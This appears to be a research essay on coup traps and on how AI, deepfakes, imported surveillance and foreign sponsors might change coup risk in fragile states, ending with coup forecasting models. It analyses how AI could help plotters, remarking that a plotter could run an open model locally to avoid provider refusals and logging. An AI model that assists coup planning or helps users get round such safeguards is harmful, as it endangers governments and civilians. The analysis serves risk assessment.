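In *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán studied 18 Latin American countries over the twentieth century and found that a recent coup raised the risk of another, but that a country's level of development made no difference. Open political competition ended the cycle. Presidents in competitive systems faced a lower risk on average, and it stayed about the same however long the country had gone without a coup, whereas presidents in uncompetitive systems became safer as that time grew.

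In *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, Lehoucq (2026) extends the record to 2014 and counts more than 320 coups, just under half of which removed the president. Six countries escaped the coup trap, in two ways. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents and built dictatorships that lasted for decades.

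Six countries are a small sample, and soldiers took power again in both Chile and Uruguay in 1973. Elections may also protect African governments less. Collier and Hoeffler found that neither democracy nor repression significantly affected the risk of a plot there, though few African countries had competitive elections for most of the period they studied.

AI could make the peaceful route harder, because losing parties will accept an election result only if they believe it, and fabricated recordings of fraud could give them reason to doubt it. It could also make the repressive route easier by helping a ruler who wanted to purge his army decide whom to remove.

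### The record since 2020

*Africa coups*, a list by the news agency AFP published on Modern Ghana, records ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025. Myanmar's coup in February 2021 brings the worldwide total to at least 11. The table lists these and the two most recent failed attempts. It omits other failures, including one in Bolivia in 2024.

| Date | Country | Led by | Outcome |
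|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Mali | Five colonels | Succeeded |
| February 2021 | Myanmar | General Min Aung Hlaing | Succeeded |
| May 2021 | Mali | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Succeeded |
| September 2021 | Guinea | Lieutenant-Colonel Mamady Doumbouya | Succeeded |
| October 2021 | Sudan | General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | Succeeded |
| January 2022 | Burkina Faso | Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba | Succeeded |
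| September 2022 | Burkina Faso | Captain Ibrahim Traoré | Succeeded |
| July 2023 | Niger | General Abdourahamane Tchiani | Succeeded |
| August 2023 | Gabon | General Brice Oligui Nguema | Succeeded |
| October 2025 | Madagascar | Colonel Michael Randrianirina | Succeeded |
| November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | A group of officers | Succeeded |
| December 2025 | Benin | Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri | Failed |
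| August 2026 | Niger | Reportedly junior officers and frontline soldiers | Failed |

Counts of coups differ because some cases are hard to classify. When Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died in April 2021, the army installed his son instead of the speaker of parliament, whom the constitution named as successor. AFP leaves this out of its count, though some scholars call it a coup. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers stopped the electoral process three days after the vote, and some West African politicians suspected that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had arranged the coup himself to avoid losing.

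Seven of the eight African countries where coups succeeded had already had a successful one. In Madagascar, the same army unit that helped Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009 turned against him in 2025. These cases fit the idea of a trap, but they are weak evidence on their own because 43 of Africa's 54 countries have had a coup attempt, by the Africa Center's count.

Colonels or more junior officers led at least six of the 11 successful coups. Singh found that generals succeed more often, and this list can't contradict that because it leaves out failed attempts, but it does show that a colonel who commands the right unit can succeed. In Niger in 2023, Tchiani's presidential guard detained Bazoum, and the army's leaders endorsed the coup the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed. Tchiani needed one unit to act and the rest of the army to accept the result.

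### Why the same increase in risk does more harm

Suppose the chance of a successful coup is 1% a year in a stable state and 7% in a state that has recently had one. Both rates are invented, but 7% is plausible for a high-risk state, because Belkin and Schofer's riskiest cases had a coup or attempt about every seven years, and about half of attempts succeed.

If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of at least one coup in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. A yearly risk of 1% in the stable state gives a five-year risk of 4.9%, and a yearly risk of 7% in the fragile state gives 30%. If AI raised both yearly risks by half, to 1.5% and 10.5%, the five-year risks would be 7.3% and 43%. Among 100 states of each kind, two or three more stable states and about 12 more fragile ones would have a coup within five years.

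The trap would magnify any risk that AI adds over time. Suppose a state's yearly risk of a coup is 7% for ten years after one, then falls to 1% if there hasn't been another. The state has a 48% chance of getting through those ten years without a coup, and the average gap between coups is about 56 years. If AI raised both rates by half, the chance of ten years without a coup would fall to 33% and the average gap to about 28 years. Coups would be almost twice as frequent, because fewer states would reach the lower rate. This assumes that coups themselves raise the risk of further coups, as Londregan and Poole concluded.

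The comparison also assumes that AI raises the risk by the same proportion everywhere, which it may not. To add 12 percentage points to the stable state's five-year risk, AI would have to raise its yearly risk from 1% to about 3.7%. That is possible in principle, because a plot in a stable state needs many helpers, and AI that could replace most of them would remove a much larger obstacle than it would in a fragile state.

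### What could today's tools add?

Planning advice would probably help plotters in a fragile state very little. Officers already know their own army, and Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968. Plots more often fail because they don't stay secret. Of the 336 plots in Collier and Hoeffler's data, 145 never reached an attempt and only 82 succeeded. If a plotter consulted a chatbot instead of a colleague, one fewer person could betray him. Commercial AI services keep records and may refuse to help, but a plotter could run an open model on his own computer.

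AI might be more useful after a coup than before it. New juntas are often short of people who can draft a budget or a law, and discontented civil servants can make governing difficult. A few loyal officials with AI tools could draft more of these documents, but the junta would still need people to collect taxes and pay teachers.

Persuasion matters more, because a coup depends on what other officers decide. AI can write thousands of personal messages to soldiers who haven't been paid. But an officer deciding whether to join a coup is more likely to believe someone he trained with than an anonymous message. AI is also less fluent in many of the languages that soldiers in poor countries speak at home.

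Cheap drones can threaten a leader without any help from his guards. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a military parade, and in November 2021 drones hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Both men survived, and neither government fell. Killing a leader does not by itself put the killer in power. When Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died of wounds from a battle with rebels, the country's generals chose his successor within a day. Most such drones have human pilots, so AI has added little to them so far.

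Four features of fragile states limit what AI could do for plotters:

- **Little digital administration.** Taking over a ministry's software gives little control if most of its records are on paper and its staff take orders by phone.
- **Poor connectivity.** Most people in countries such as Niger and Chad are not online, so AI-made propaganda reaches fewer of them than radio does. Officers in the capital do have smartphones, however, and plotters care most about them.
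- **Few automated forces.** Several armies in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, fly armed drones, but human crews operate them. Hackers would find no robot army to capture.
- **Small plots.** AI that replaces helpers adds less when a plot needs few of them.

In the earlier example, where each plotter is 90% likely to stay loyal, cutting a plot from 20 people to five made it almost five times as likely to hold together. If a colonel needs only five people and AI replaces two of them, the chance rises from 59% to 73%, or by about a quarter. Today's tools offer plotters only small improvements in their odds, and fragile states are therefore much more exposed to them than stable states are. Stable states have more to fear from AI that could do most of a plot's work.

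### Gabon's video and the false coups of 2025

Gabon is the usual example of a coup attempt prompted by a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018, and his government revealed little about his condition. Rumours spread that he was incapacitated or dead. At New Year the government released a recorded address in which his face looked stiff and his eyes hardly moved. Some viewers, including an opposition politician, said it was a deepfake.

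On 7 January 2019 soldiers led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang seized the state radio station in Libreville, the capital, and called on people to rise up. Obiang said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. Loyal forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the plotters and arrested Obiang. The government also cut off the internet.

Specialists who later examined the video found no clear evidence of manipulation, and Bongo's stroke could explain how he looked. The best-known coup attempt linked to a deepfake therefore probably involved a genuine recording. It is also unclear how much the video mattered, since the long silence about a sick president might have provoked the soldiers anyway. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public knows recordings can be faked the "liar's dividend".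 Gabon's government had the opposite problem, because it could not persuade everyone that a probably genuine video was real.

Bongo stayed in office until August 2023, when the commander of the presidential guard removed him within an hour of the announcement that he had won re-election. The 2019 plotters, led by a lieutenant, had seized a radio station but did not control the guard. Control of the guard made far more difference than any doubt about the president's health.

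By 2025 fake coup stories were common. In May, false posts claimed there had been a coup in Ivory Coast, where President Alassane Ouattara remained in power and won another term that October. In December, an AI-made news report of a coup in France drew millions of views, and President Emmanuel Macron said a worried African head of state had written to ask him what was happening.

Burkina Faso was a frequent subject of fabrications. News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) mentions a fact-checkers' report on several from 2025. In June, a deepfake appeared to show a military attaché exposing a plot. Another video, supposedly of crowds supporting Traoré after an alleged coup attempt, came from Cameroon in 2014, so that deception did not require AI.

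Both videos would have helped Traoré more than his opponents, because they presented him as a popular leader under attack. Reports of a foiled plot on 3 January 2026 led hundreds of his supporters to occupy roundabouts and squares in the capital overnight to protect him. News Ghana found no confirmation of the plot from the government or major international news organisations. It does not say that AI helped spread the reports, but the episode shows that an unconfirmed story about a coup can bring people onto the streets.

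Nobody has shown that a fake video caused or decided a coup. If officers join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a convincing fake of the army chief surrendering could influence them for an hour while nobody could reach him. Benin's coup attempt in December 2025 gives reason to doubt that such a video would be enough. Real soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. The foreign minister said that large parts of the army remained loyal, according to TRT World's *Soldiers in Benin announce power grab, removing President Talon*, and the attempt failed after Nigeria sent fighter jets to help the government. Officers who can telephone one another will not be fooled for long, and repeated false alarms could make them slower to believe reports of a real coup.

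Fakes might do more harm in the months before a coup. Lehoucq describes an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon, and argues that plotters exploit it. Steady false reports of mutinies and dying presidents could create that atmosphere with little effort. Their effect would be hard to measure, because fragile states have many real crises too.

### Could AI protect governments instead?

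Monitoring that could protect a party leader from his colleagues might also help governments in fragile states find plots. Almost half of the plots in Collier and Hoeffler's data ended before an attempt, so governments often uncover them without AI.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a whole army than in a small ruling circle. In an army of 30,000 that included 20 plotters, a system that was 99% accurate would flag nearly all 20 and about 300 innocent soldiers. A junta that arrested everyone flagged would give hundreds of soldiers and their friends a new grievance. The problem would be worst for plots among junior officers and frontline troops like those in Niger, because so many people fit that description.

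AI used to detect coup plots would also have less data to search in fragile states, where security services may hold few reliable records and soldiers at a remote garrison can plan a mutiny face to face. The people running the system may themselves be plotters. In Niger in 2023, the president's own guard overthrew him, so an alert sent to its commander would have gone to one of the plotters.

Even a monitoring system that worked could hide the danger of a coup without removing it. Belkin and Schofer point out that Syria under the Assad family went for decades without a successful coup. The family protected itself by promoting loyalists and setting rival forces to watch one another, while the country's underlying weaknesses remained. Such methods can also ruin an army. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, Syria's army collapsed within two weeks and Bashar al-Assad fled. In the Sahel,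 where juntas promised to win a war, monitoring that drove out capable officers could worsen the defeats that lead soldiers to plot.

AI would probably help incumbents most by helping the army pay its soldiers on time and track its supplies, which would address the complaints behind the Termit mutiny. More money alone might not help. Collier and Hoeffler found that higher military spending may even have raised the risk of a plot, though they stressed that this result was provisional.

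### Which fragile states would be most exposed?

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, one suggestion was that AI would most threaten states that combine weak state capacity, digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical points, and weak civilian control of the armed forces. Nobody has tested this idea, and the evidence is uneven.

Weak civilian control is the best-supported explanation for why coups recur in fragile states. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coups across 150 countries and four decades. Weak state capacity is also consistent with Collier and Hoeffler's finding that coup plots get further in poor countries.

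Concentrated infrastructure has no comparable record, because no plotters have yet won by capturing a digital system. It also tends to conflict with the first condition, since the weakest states have the least to capture. But poor countries can build central systems quickly. In 2020 Togo, where the army had installed the president's son after the president died in 2005, used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose poor people for emergency payments, and sent the money to their phones. Some countries also rely on a few internet connections to the outside world. In March 2024 damage to several undersea cables disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries.

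Fragile states would be most exposed if they digitised their payments and identity records before bringing their armies under civilian control. Plotters would still need soldiers to take the capital, but afterwards they could pay supporters and cut off opponents with far fewer civil servants. Governments could reduce the danger by preventing the army from controlling these systems and by maintaining another way to pay people.

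## Can foreign sponsors supply the AI that weak states lack?

Weak states have few digital systems for AI to take over, but a foreign government could supply its own. It could sell a ministry facial-recognition cameras, send drones and their crews, or run AI at home and pass on the results. Foreign governments backed coup plotters and protected rulers long before AI, and their record gives some idea of whom they would help and how often they would succeed.

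### Do sponsors start coups or stop them?

Thyne (2010), in *Supporter of stability or agent of agitation*, found that hostile American signals towards Latin American governments made coups more likely between 1960 and 1999, while supportive signals made them less likely. Signals had more effect when they specifically mentioned the military and when the country's economy became more dependent on the United States. This fits Singh's theory that officers join the side they expect to win, because every officer receives the same public signal from Washington at once. But Washington may have turned against governments that were already in trouble, which would make its signals look more powerful than they were.

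Secret efforts to remove governments have a poor record. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 70 American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them covert, according to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an essay on her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018). In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, she reports that 39 of the 64 failed to replace their target, and that the American role in most of these failures became public. These figures don't measure how often foreign-backed coups succeed, because the book also counts other methods, such as assassination.

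Guatemala in 1954 was one of the successes. The CIA trained about 480 exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas, a force too weak to defeat the army. It also broadcast reports of a large rebel advance from a radio station it passed off as being inside the country. Officers feared that the United States would invade if the exiles lost, so they refused to fight, and President Jacobo Árbenz resigned. The CIA had given the plotters a way to make victory look certain, which they had lacked. AI could now produce that kind of broadcast cheaply, but the officers feared an invasion because the United States had the power to carry one out.

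It is harder to count how often sponsors have protected rulers, because a coup that officers decide against leaves no record. In 1964, French paratroopers restored President Léon M'ba of Gabon within two days of a coup. In Africa's two most recent failed coups, Nigerian jets helped Benin's government in December 2025 and Russian troops helped Niger's in August 2026.

Sponsors do not always act, however. When Niger's presidential guard overthrew Mohamed Bazoum in 2023, France and the United States had about 2,500 troops in the country between them, but neither intervened. A month later, French soldiers stationed in Gabon also did not intervene when the presidential guard there removed Ali Bongo. The United States flew surveillance drones from a large base at Agadez in Niger, but it was using them to look for jihadists, and better AI on board would not have made it fight for Bazoum.

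### Who controls imported AI?

Buying AI from abroad gives a government new capabilities but also gives other people ways to use them against it.

| Import | The buyer's own officials | The seller | The seller's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform | Whoever runs the control room can watch the leader | Can copy data or stop maintenance | Can demand the data and pass it to a rival |
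| Drones with foreign crews | Have little control over them | Can withdraw the crews | Can ground the drones or change sides |
| Frontier model through a provider | Can turn it on the leader within the provider's limits | Can read requests, refuse them or cut off access | Can order a cut-off or demand records |
| Open model on local computers | Can run the same model for a plot | Cannot switch it off, but could have hidden a loyalty in it | Cannot switch it off, but can restrict sales of chips |

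According to Human Rights Watch, authorities in Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, began using 335 cameras in December 2020 as part of a "safe city" project with the Chinese company Huawei. The system could scan faces and number plates and look for people on a wanted list. Seven weeks later the army overthrew the elected government and took control of the cameras. Nobody has shown that the cameras helped the army seize power, but it could immediately use them against opponents of the coup.

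Foreign suppliers can also gain access to their clients' data. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had copied their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officers get into the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it. If that report is right, Huawei technicians knew whom the government was watching. Georgetown's Africa-China Initiative notes a wider debate about whether China's digital exports inevitably serve its intelligence interests.

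A provider of frontier models can learn even more, because customers explain what they want. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also drafted promotional material about sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. A president who asked such a service to screen his generals would reveal to a foreign company which of them he suspected.

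Providers have also cut off states. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. A cut-off therefore does less harm to a customer that has warning and another supplier.

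The US Department of Defense also fears this dependence. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the California ruling against it covered only one. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority treated the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude as "manipulating" the product, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse national-security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted by ABC News.

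A small state would find it harder than the Pentagon to replace a supplier, because every American provider might refuse to serve it if Washington objected to its actions. Its alternative would probably be a Chinese provider, which would answer to Beijing.

Open models avoid this problem, though they are some months behind the best closed ones. A government can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission, but so can a colonel who wants to overthrow it.

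None of these imports would quickly fix what makes AI less useful in a fragile state. A sponsor can provide access to a model in a day, but would need years to turn paper land registers and cash payrolls into digital systems the model could run.

### What has China exported?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, compiled mostly from companies' own announcements. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

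Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy imported 18.2 surveillance AI deals, compared with 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. Beraja and colleagues therefore examine whether two countries trade in surveillance AI more often than their trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, would suggest. By this measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 42 points. The United States showed no such bias.

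Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Their purchases of other advanced technology did not rise in those years, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. The purchases coincided with declines in election quality, but a ruler who is tightening control might buy surveillance AI and rig elections for the same reason, so the AI need not have caused the decline. The measure of unrest is also broad, because the software that compiles it from news reports counts investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

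The timing suggests that these governments were worried about crowds, and city cameras capture little of what officers discuss in their barracks. The study is also a poor guide to the most coup-prone states, because its main analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which exclude Niger, for example.

In March 2026, Britain's Institute of Development Studies published a more recent study of AI surveillance in 11 African countries. According to Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, China is by far the largest supplier to the continent's governments and has sold to all 11. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts the 11 countries' spending on facial recognition and car tracking at more than $2 billion, of which Nigeria spent over $470 million. Chinese banks often provide the money. CMS's *AI-Enabled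 Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) reports that the loans commonly require governments to buy from Chinese companies, and that the study found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce crime.

The 11 countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. None is among the eight African countries that have had a successful coup since 2020. The researchers chose which countries to study, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that surveillance prevents coups or that juntas don't buy it. But the large documented contracts have gone to states with big cities and governments that can borrow.

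Companies outside China also supply surveillance technology. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance* (2023) reports that five countries were together spending at least $1bn a year on a range of digital surveillance from companies in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel and China. A buyer can therefore spread its contracts among suppliers, although one that relies on a single lender may have to buy from that lender's companies.

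### What do Russia, Turkey and the Emirates provide?

Russia mainly supplies the Sahel with soldiers. Africa Corps, which Russia set up in late 2023 to replace the mercenary company Wagner, answers to Russia's armed forces. Estimates of its strength in Mali range from about 1,000 people, in African Arguments' *900 Tankers Under Escort* (2026), to more than 2,500, in LB.ua. LB.ua is a Ukrainian outlet, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. According to both sources, the force helps protect the junta, and Russia gets access to Mali's resources in return.

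Russia has also shipped heavy equipment to Mali through the port of Conakry in Guinea. LB.ua, citing the investigative group The Sentry, lists tanks, artillery, jamming systems and drones that arrived on five ships from January 2025 onward. Africa Intelligence's *Moscow reinforces security footprint* (2026) reports that Africa Corps planned to install a drone-jamming station at Kayes, in western Mali. Neither account mentions AI.

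This protection has clear limits. On 25 April 2026 the jihadist group JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked several Malian cities at once and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, whom many observers saw as Moscow's closest ally in the junta. Junta leader General Assimi Goïta then took over the ministry, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* (2026). Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, concludes that the Russians keep substantial firepower but struggle to turn it into lasting control of territory. Goïta nevertheless remains in office. Protecting him from his own officers takes far fewer soldiers than holding a country more than twice the size of France.

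Turkey has supplied Mali with two kinds of armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2 and the larger Akinci, which help protect fuel convoys to the capital. The maker, Baykar, advertises AI features on the Akinci, but the reports from Mali don't describe their use. According to Africa Intelligence's *The secret operations of Assimi Goïta’s new Turkish 'commando'* (2026), a private company founded in Istanbul in 2025 also advises and trains the junta's elite troops. A ruler needs the loyalty of these troops most, and their trainers may learn a good deal about it.

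The best-documented use of more autonomous weapons in a weak state comes from Libya. In 2021 United Nations experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. They wrote that operators could programme the drone to attack without a data link. They did not establish that it had ever chosen a human target by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack.

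The Emirates backed the other side in that war. In 2020 a BBC investigation concluded that the Emirates had supplied and operated Chinese-made Wing Loong drones at an air base used by Khalifa Haftar, the commander who was trying to capture Tripoli. The Emirates has denied breaching the UN arms embargo. Haftar's air power depended heavily on a foreign government that could have withdrawn it at any time. His offensive collapsed after Turkey sent drones and advisers to help the government in Tripoli. He was fighting a civil war from outside the capital rather than attempting a coup.

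Insurgents can now get drones without a state's help. Soha's *Phiến quân JNIM gây thương vong nặng nề cho lính đánh thuê* (2026) reports 96 JNIM drone attacks in the region between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 81 in all of 2025. If coup plotters could get drones as easily, a government's imported fleet would give it less of an advantage against them.

Clients try not to depend on any one sponsor. In November 2026 Goïta received General Dagvin Anderson, who commands American forces in Africa, to discuss fighting jihadists. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : le chef d'AFRICOM reçu par Assimi Goïta à Bamako* (2026) reports that he had also met Iran's deputy defence minister and that his government had decorated a Russian general. Having several sponsors protects him if one leaves, but it also gives more foreign governments contacts in his army.

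### Was the capture of Nicolás Maduro an AI-enabled coup?

On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and his wife in Caracas and flew them to the United States to face drug charges. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through the data company Palantir. Business Today's *US used Anthropic’s Claude AI in mission to capture Nicolás Maduro* said that nobody had disclosed what the model did, and that Anthropic would not comment on whether it was used. Savage Minds adds that the military used an earlier version of Maven, a Palantir-led system that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals and suggests targets.

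Later court documents added less than some reports claimed. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) repeats a correspondent's statement that the September appeals ruling confirmed Claude's involvement. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from RedState, a conservative outlet that supports the administration, says Anthropic itself had put press reports identifying the operation into the court record. The dispute over Claude's restrictions came to a head after the company raised concerns about that operation. This makes Claude's involvement more believable, but it doesn't show whether the model helped to find Maduro or merely summarised documents.

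In the US operation to capture Maduro, people did the work that officials have described. *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, credited the agency's cyber intelligence officers with helping troops find Maduro within minutes of landing. AI may have saved analysts some time, but the operation was still large, with more than 150 aircraft.

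Maduro's removal was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the people who removed him were not part of the Venezuelan state. If Venezuelan officers had arrested him with American help and taken his place, it would have been a coup with foreign backing, like the one in Iran in 1953. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, and most of his officials and commanders kept their posts. The United States gained great influence over the government by capturing Maduro, but it still needed Venezuelans to run the country.

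Maduro himself had relied on foreign protection. Reuters reported in 2019 that agreements from 2008 had let Cuba train Venezuelan military intelligence officers and help them monitor their own army. That help may be one reason he survived several plots. Cuba said 32 of its military and security personnel died in the American raid. Foreign guards can do much to protect a ruler from his own officers and still be unable to stop a stronger foreign power.

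Anthropic's concerns about the raid also suggest that a weak state using a sponsor's AI would have to worry about the company that developed it as well as the sponsor's government.

### Why would a sponsor hold back?

A sponsor who helps a coup risks exposure. Suppose the sponsor gains *B* if the coup succeeds and loses *C* if it fails and the sponsor's role becomes public, and the chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. At O'Rourke's success rate of 25 in 64, or 39%, the gain must be at least 1.6 times the loss. If AI raised the rate to 60%, the gain would need to be only two-thirds of the loss, so sponsors would have reason to attempt some operations that were previously too risky.

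AI could make a foreign sponsor's role easier or harder to hide. A sponsor that used AI to write propaganda or analyse an army's loyalties would need fewer local agents who might talk. But a plotter caught with an unusual AI system would have trouble explaining where it came from.

Sponsors also risk losing control of whatever they provide. In 2024 Niger's junta ordered American troops to leave, and Russian soldiers moved into an air base in Niamey before the Americans had gone. The United States could withdraw its drones, but if it had left a copy of a frontier model on a local server, the junta could have given it to Russia. Sponsors may also lose control of their own forces. In June 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his men towards Moscow in a brief mutiny. Russia then brought its African operations under the army, which gave it more control but made its involvement harder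 to deny.

Traditional ways of sponsoring a coup are often cheaper than AI. The CIA set aside $1 million (about $12 million today) to overthrow Mosaddeq in 1953. Few of the Chinese surveillance contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied had a published price, but the median among those that did was $22.5 million. AI would also add little to what plotters in a poor country may need, which is money for soldiers, a promise of recognition and one well-placed unit.

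A ruler who wants guards his own officers can't win over can also hire foreigners. Russian guards in the Sahel don't share barracks, a language or long-term prospects with local soldiers, so they have less reason to join whichever side those soldiers expect to win. They have some of the advantages of robot guards and are available now. But like robots controlled by a foreign company, they might stop protecting the ruler if someone abroad told them to.

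Sponsors that do want to use AI have good reason to keep it at home and send only its results. Savage Minds reports that Maven lets a handful of operators do targeting work that once took thousands of people. Even if a weak state kept all its records on paper, a sponsor could use similar analysis of satellite images and intercepted calls to warn its president that a battalion near the capital had begun to move, or to tell the battalion's commander where the president was.

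A ruler who came to rely on such warnings would give his sponsor an easy way to remove him. France and the United States had to decide in public whether to rescue Bazoum, but a sponsor that detected a plot early could say nothing, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had withheld a warning or its software had failed.

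## Can coup forecasting models take account of AI?

The US government has paid researchers to forecast political crises since the 1990s, and universities, charities and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have built models of their own. These models are fairly good at identifying the countries where a coup is most likely, but much worse at predicting when one will happen. They all estimate risk from past coups, none of which depended on AI. A forecaster can therefore use them to estimate Niger's coup risk without AI, but not how much AI adds to it.

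### How the models work

The best-known early model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whose work the CIA funds. They wanted to forecast civil wars, mass killings by governments and sudden collapses of democracy or state authority, so a coup that only replaced one general with another did not count. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) matches each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with three stable countries from the same region and year, and looks for differences two years before the outbreak.

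"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" (2010) uses only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Countries with competitive elections but bitterly polarised, winner-takes-all politics had more than 30 times the odds of instability that full autocracies had. Neural networks did not predict substantially better than this model.

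To test the model, Goldstone and colleagues forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before. But that fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable, so only about 7% of the warnings were right.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, report that the model's accuracy peaked in that decade and was relatively poor afterwards, and that the Arab uprisings of 2011 explain only part of the decline. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If a model can go out of date within a decade without AI, a technology that changed how many people a coup needs could make it obsolete much faster.

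The political scientists Michael Ward and Andreas Beger tried to forecast closer to the event. From 2014 they gave the Task Force regular six-month forecasts of irregular leadership changes, meaning coups, rebellions and protests that remove a leader illegally. During 2015 they issued new forecasts every month, within two weeks of the start of each six-month period (Ward and Beger 2017, *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*).

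*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) combined several models, each built around a different theme. The models drew on 45 irregular leadership changes between 2001 and 2014 in up to 168 countries. Each model estimated whether a country was at risk at all and, if so, how soon its leader might fall, because many countries go decades without such an event and are, for practical purposes, immune. None of the 45 cases is an example of AI ending a country's immunity.

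When soldiers took power in Thailand in May 2014, Ward and Beger's forecast put the country's risk of irregular change at about 9% over six months. In the comments on Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a reader pointed out that this meant a 91% chance of no such change, and Beger agreed, explaining that the forecasts were always low because the events were so rare. The 45 irregular changes imply an average risk of roughly 1% per country in any six months, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the average. That made the forecast useful, although anyone who read it as a yes-or-no prediction would have expected no coup.

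CoupCast, which Curtis Bell created at the American foundation One Earth Future, used machine learning to estimate monthly coup risk. It relied on REIGN, a dataset that records each country's leader and regime type and when its elections are due. According to One Earth Future, REIGN starts in 1950 and covers more than 2,300 leaders in 201 countries. The published estimates stop in August 2021, just before the coups in Guinea and Sudan. The foundation handed the project to the University of Central Florida that December, and its executive director told *The Washington Post* that he had come to doubt whether the forecasts could influence policy. Jonathan Powell, who compiled the standard coup dataset with Clayton Thyne, now directs CoupCast, and its contributors were preparing a relaunch for spring 2025.

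Ward and Beger also used REIGN to forecast coups for 2020. Their model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each sorting countries by a series of simple questions. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), by IMF economists, used decision trees too. Its model was trained on data up to 2019 and tested on the following three years.

| Model | Main inputs | Result on years outside the training data |
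|---|---|---|
| Goldstone and colleagues, all instability | Regime type, infant mortality, conflict nearby, discrimination | 18 of 21 outbreaks in the riskiest fifth, 1995–2004 |
| Predictive Heuristics, coup attempts | REIGN, ethnic groups' access to power, V-Dem's democracy data, infant mortality, mobile phones, internet use | AUC of 0.81, 2010–2019 |
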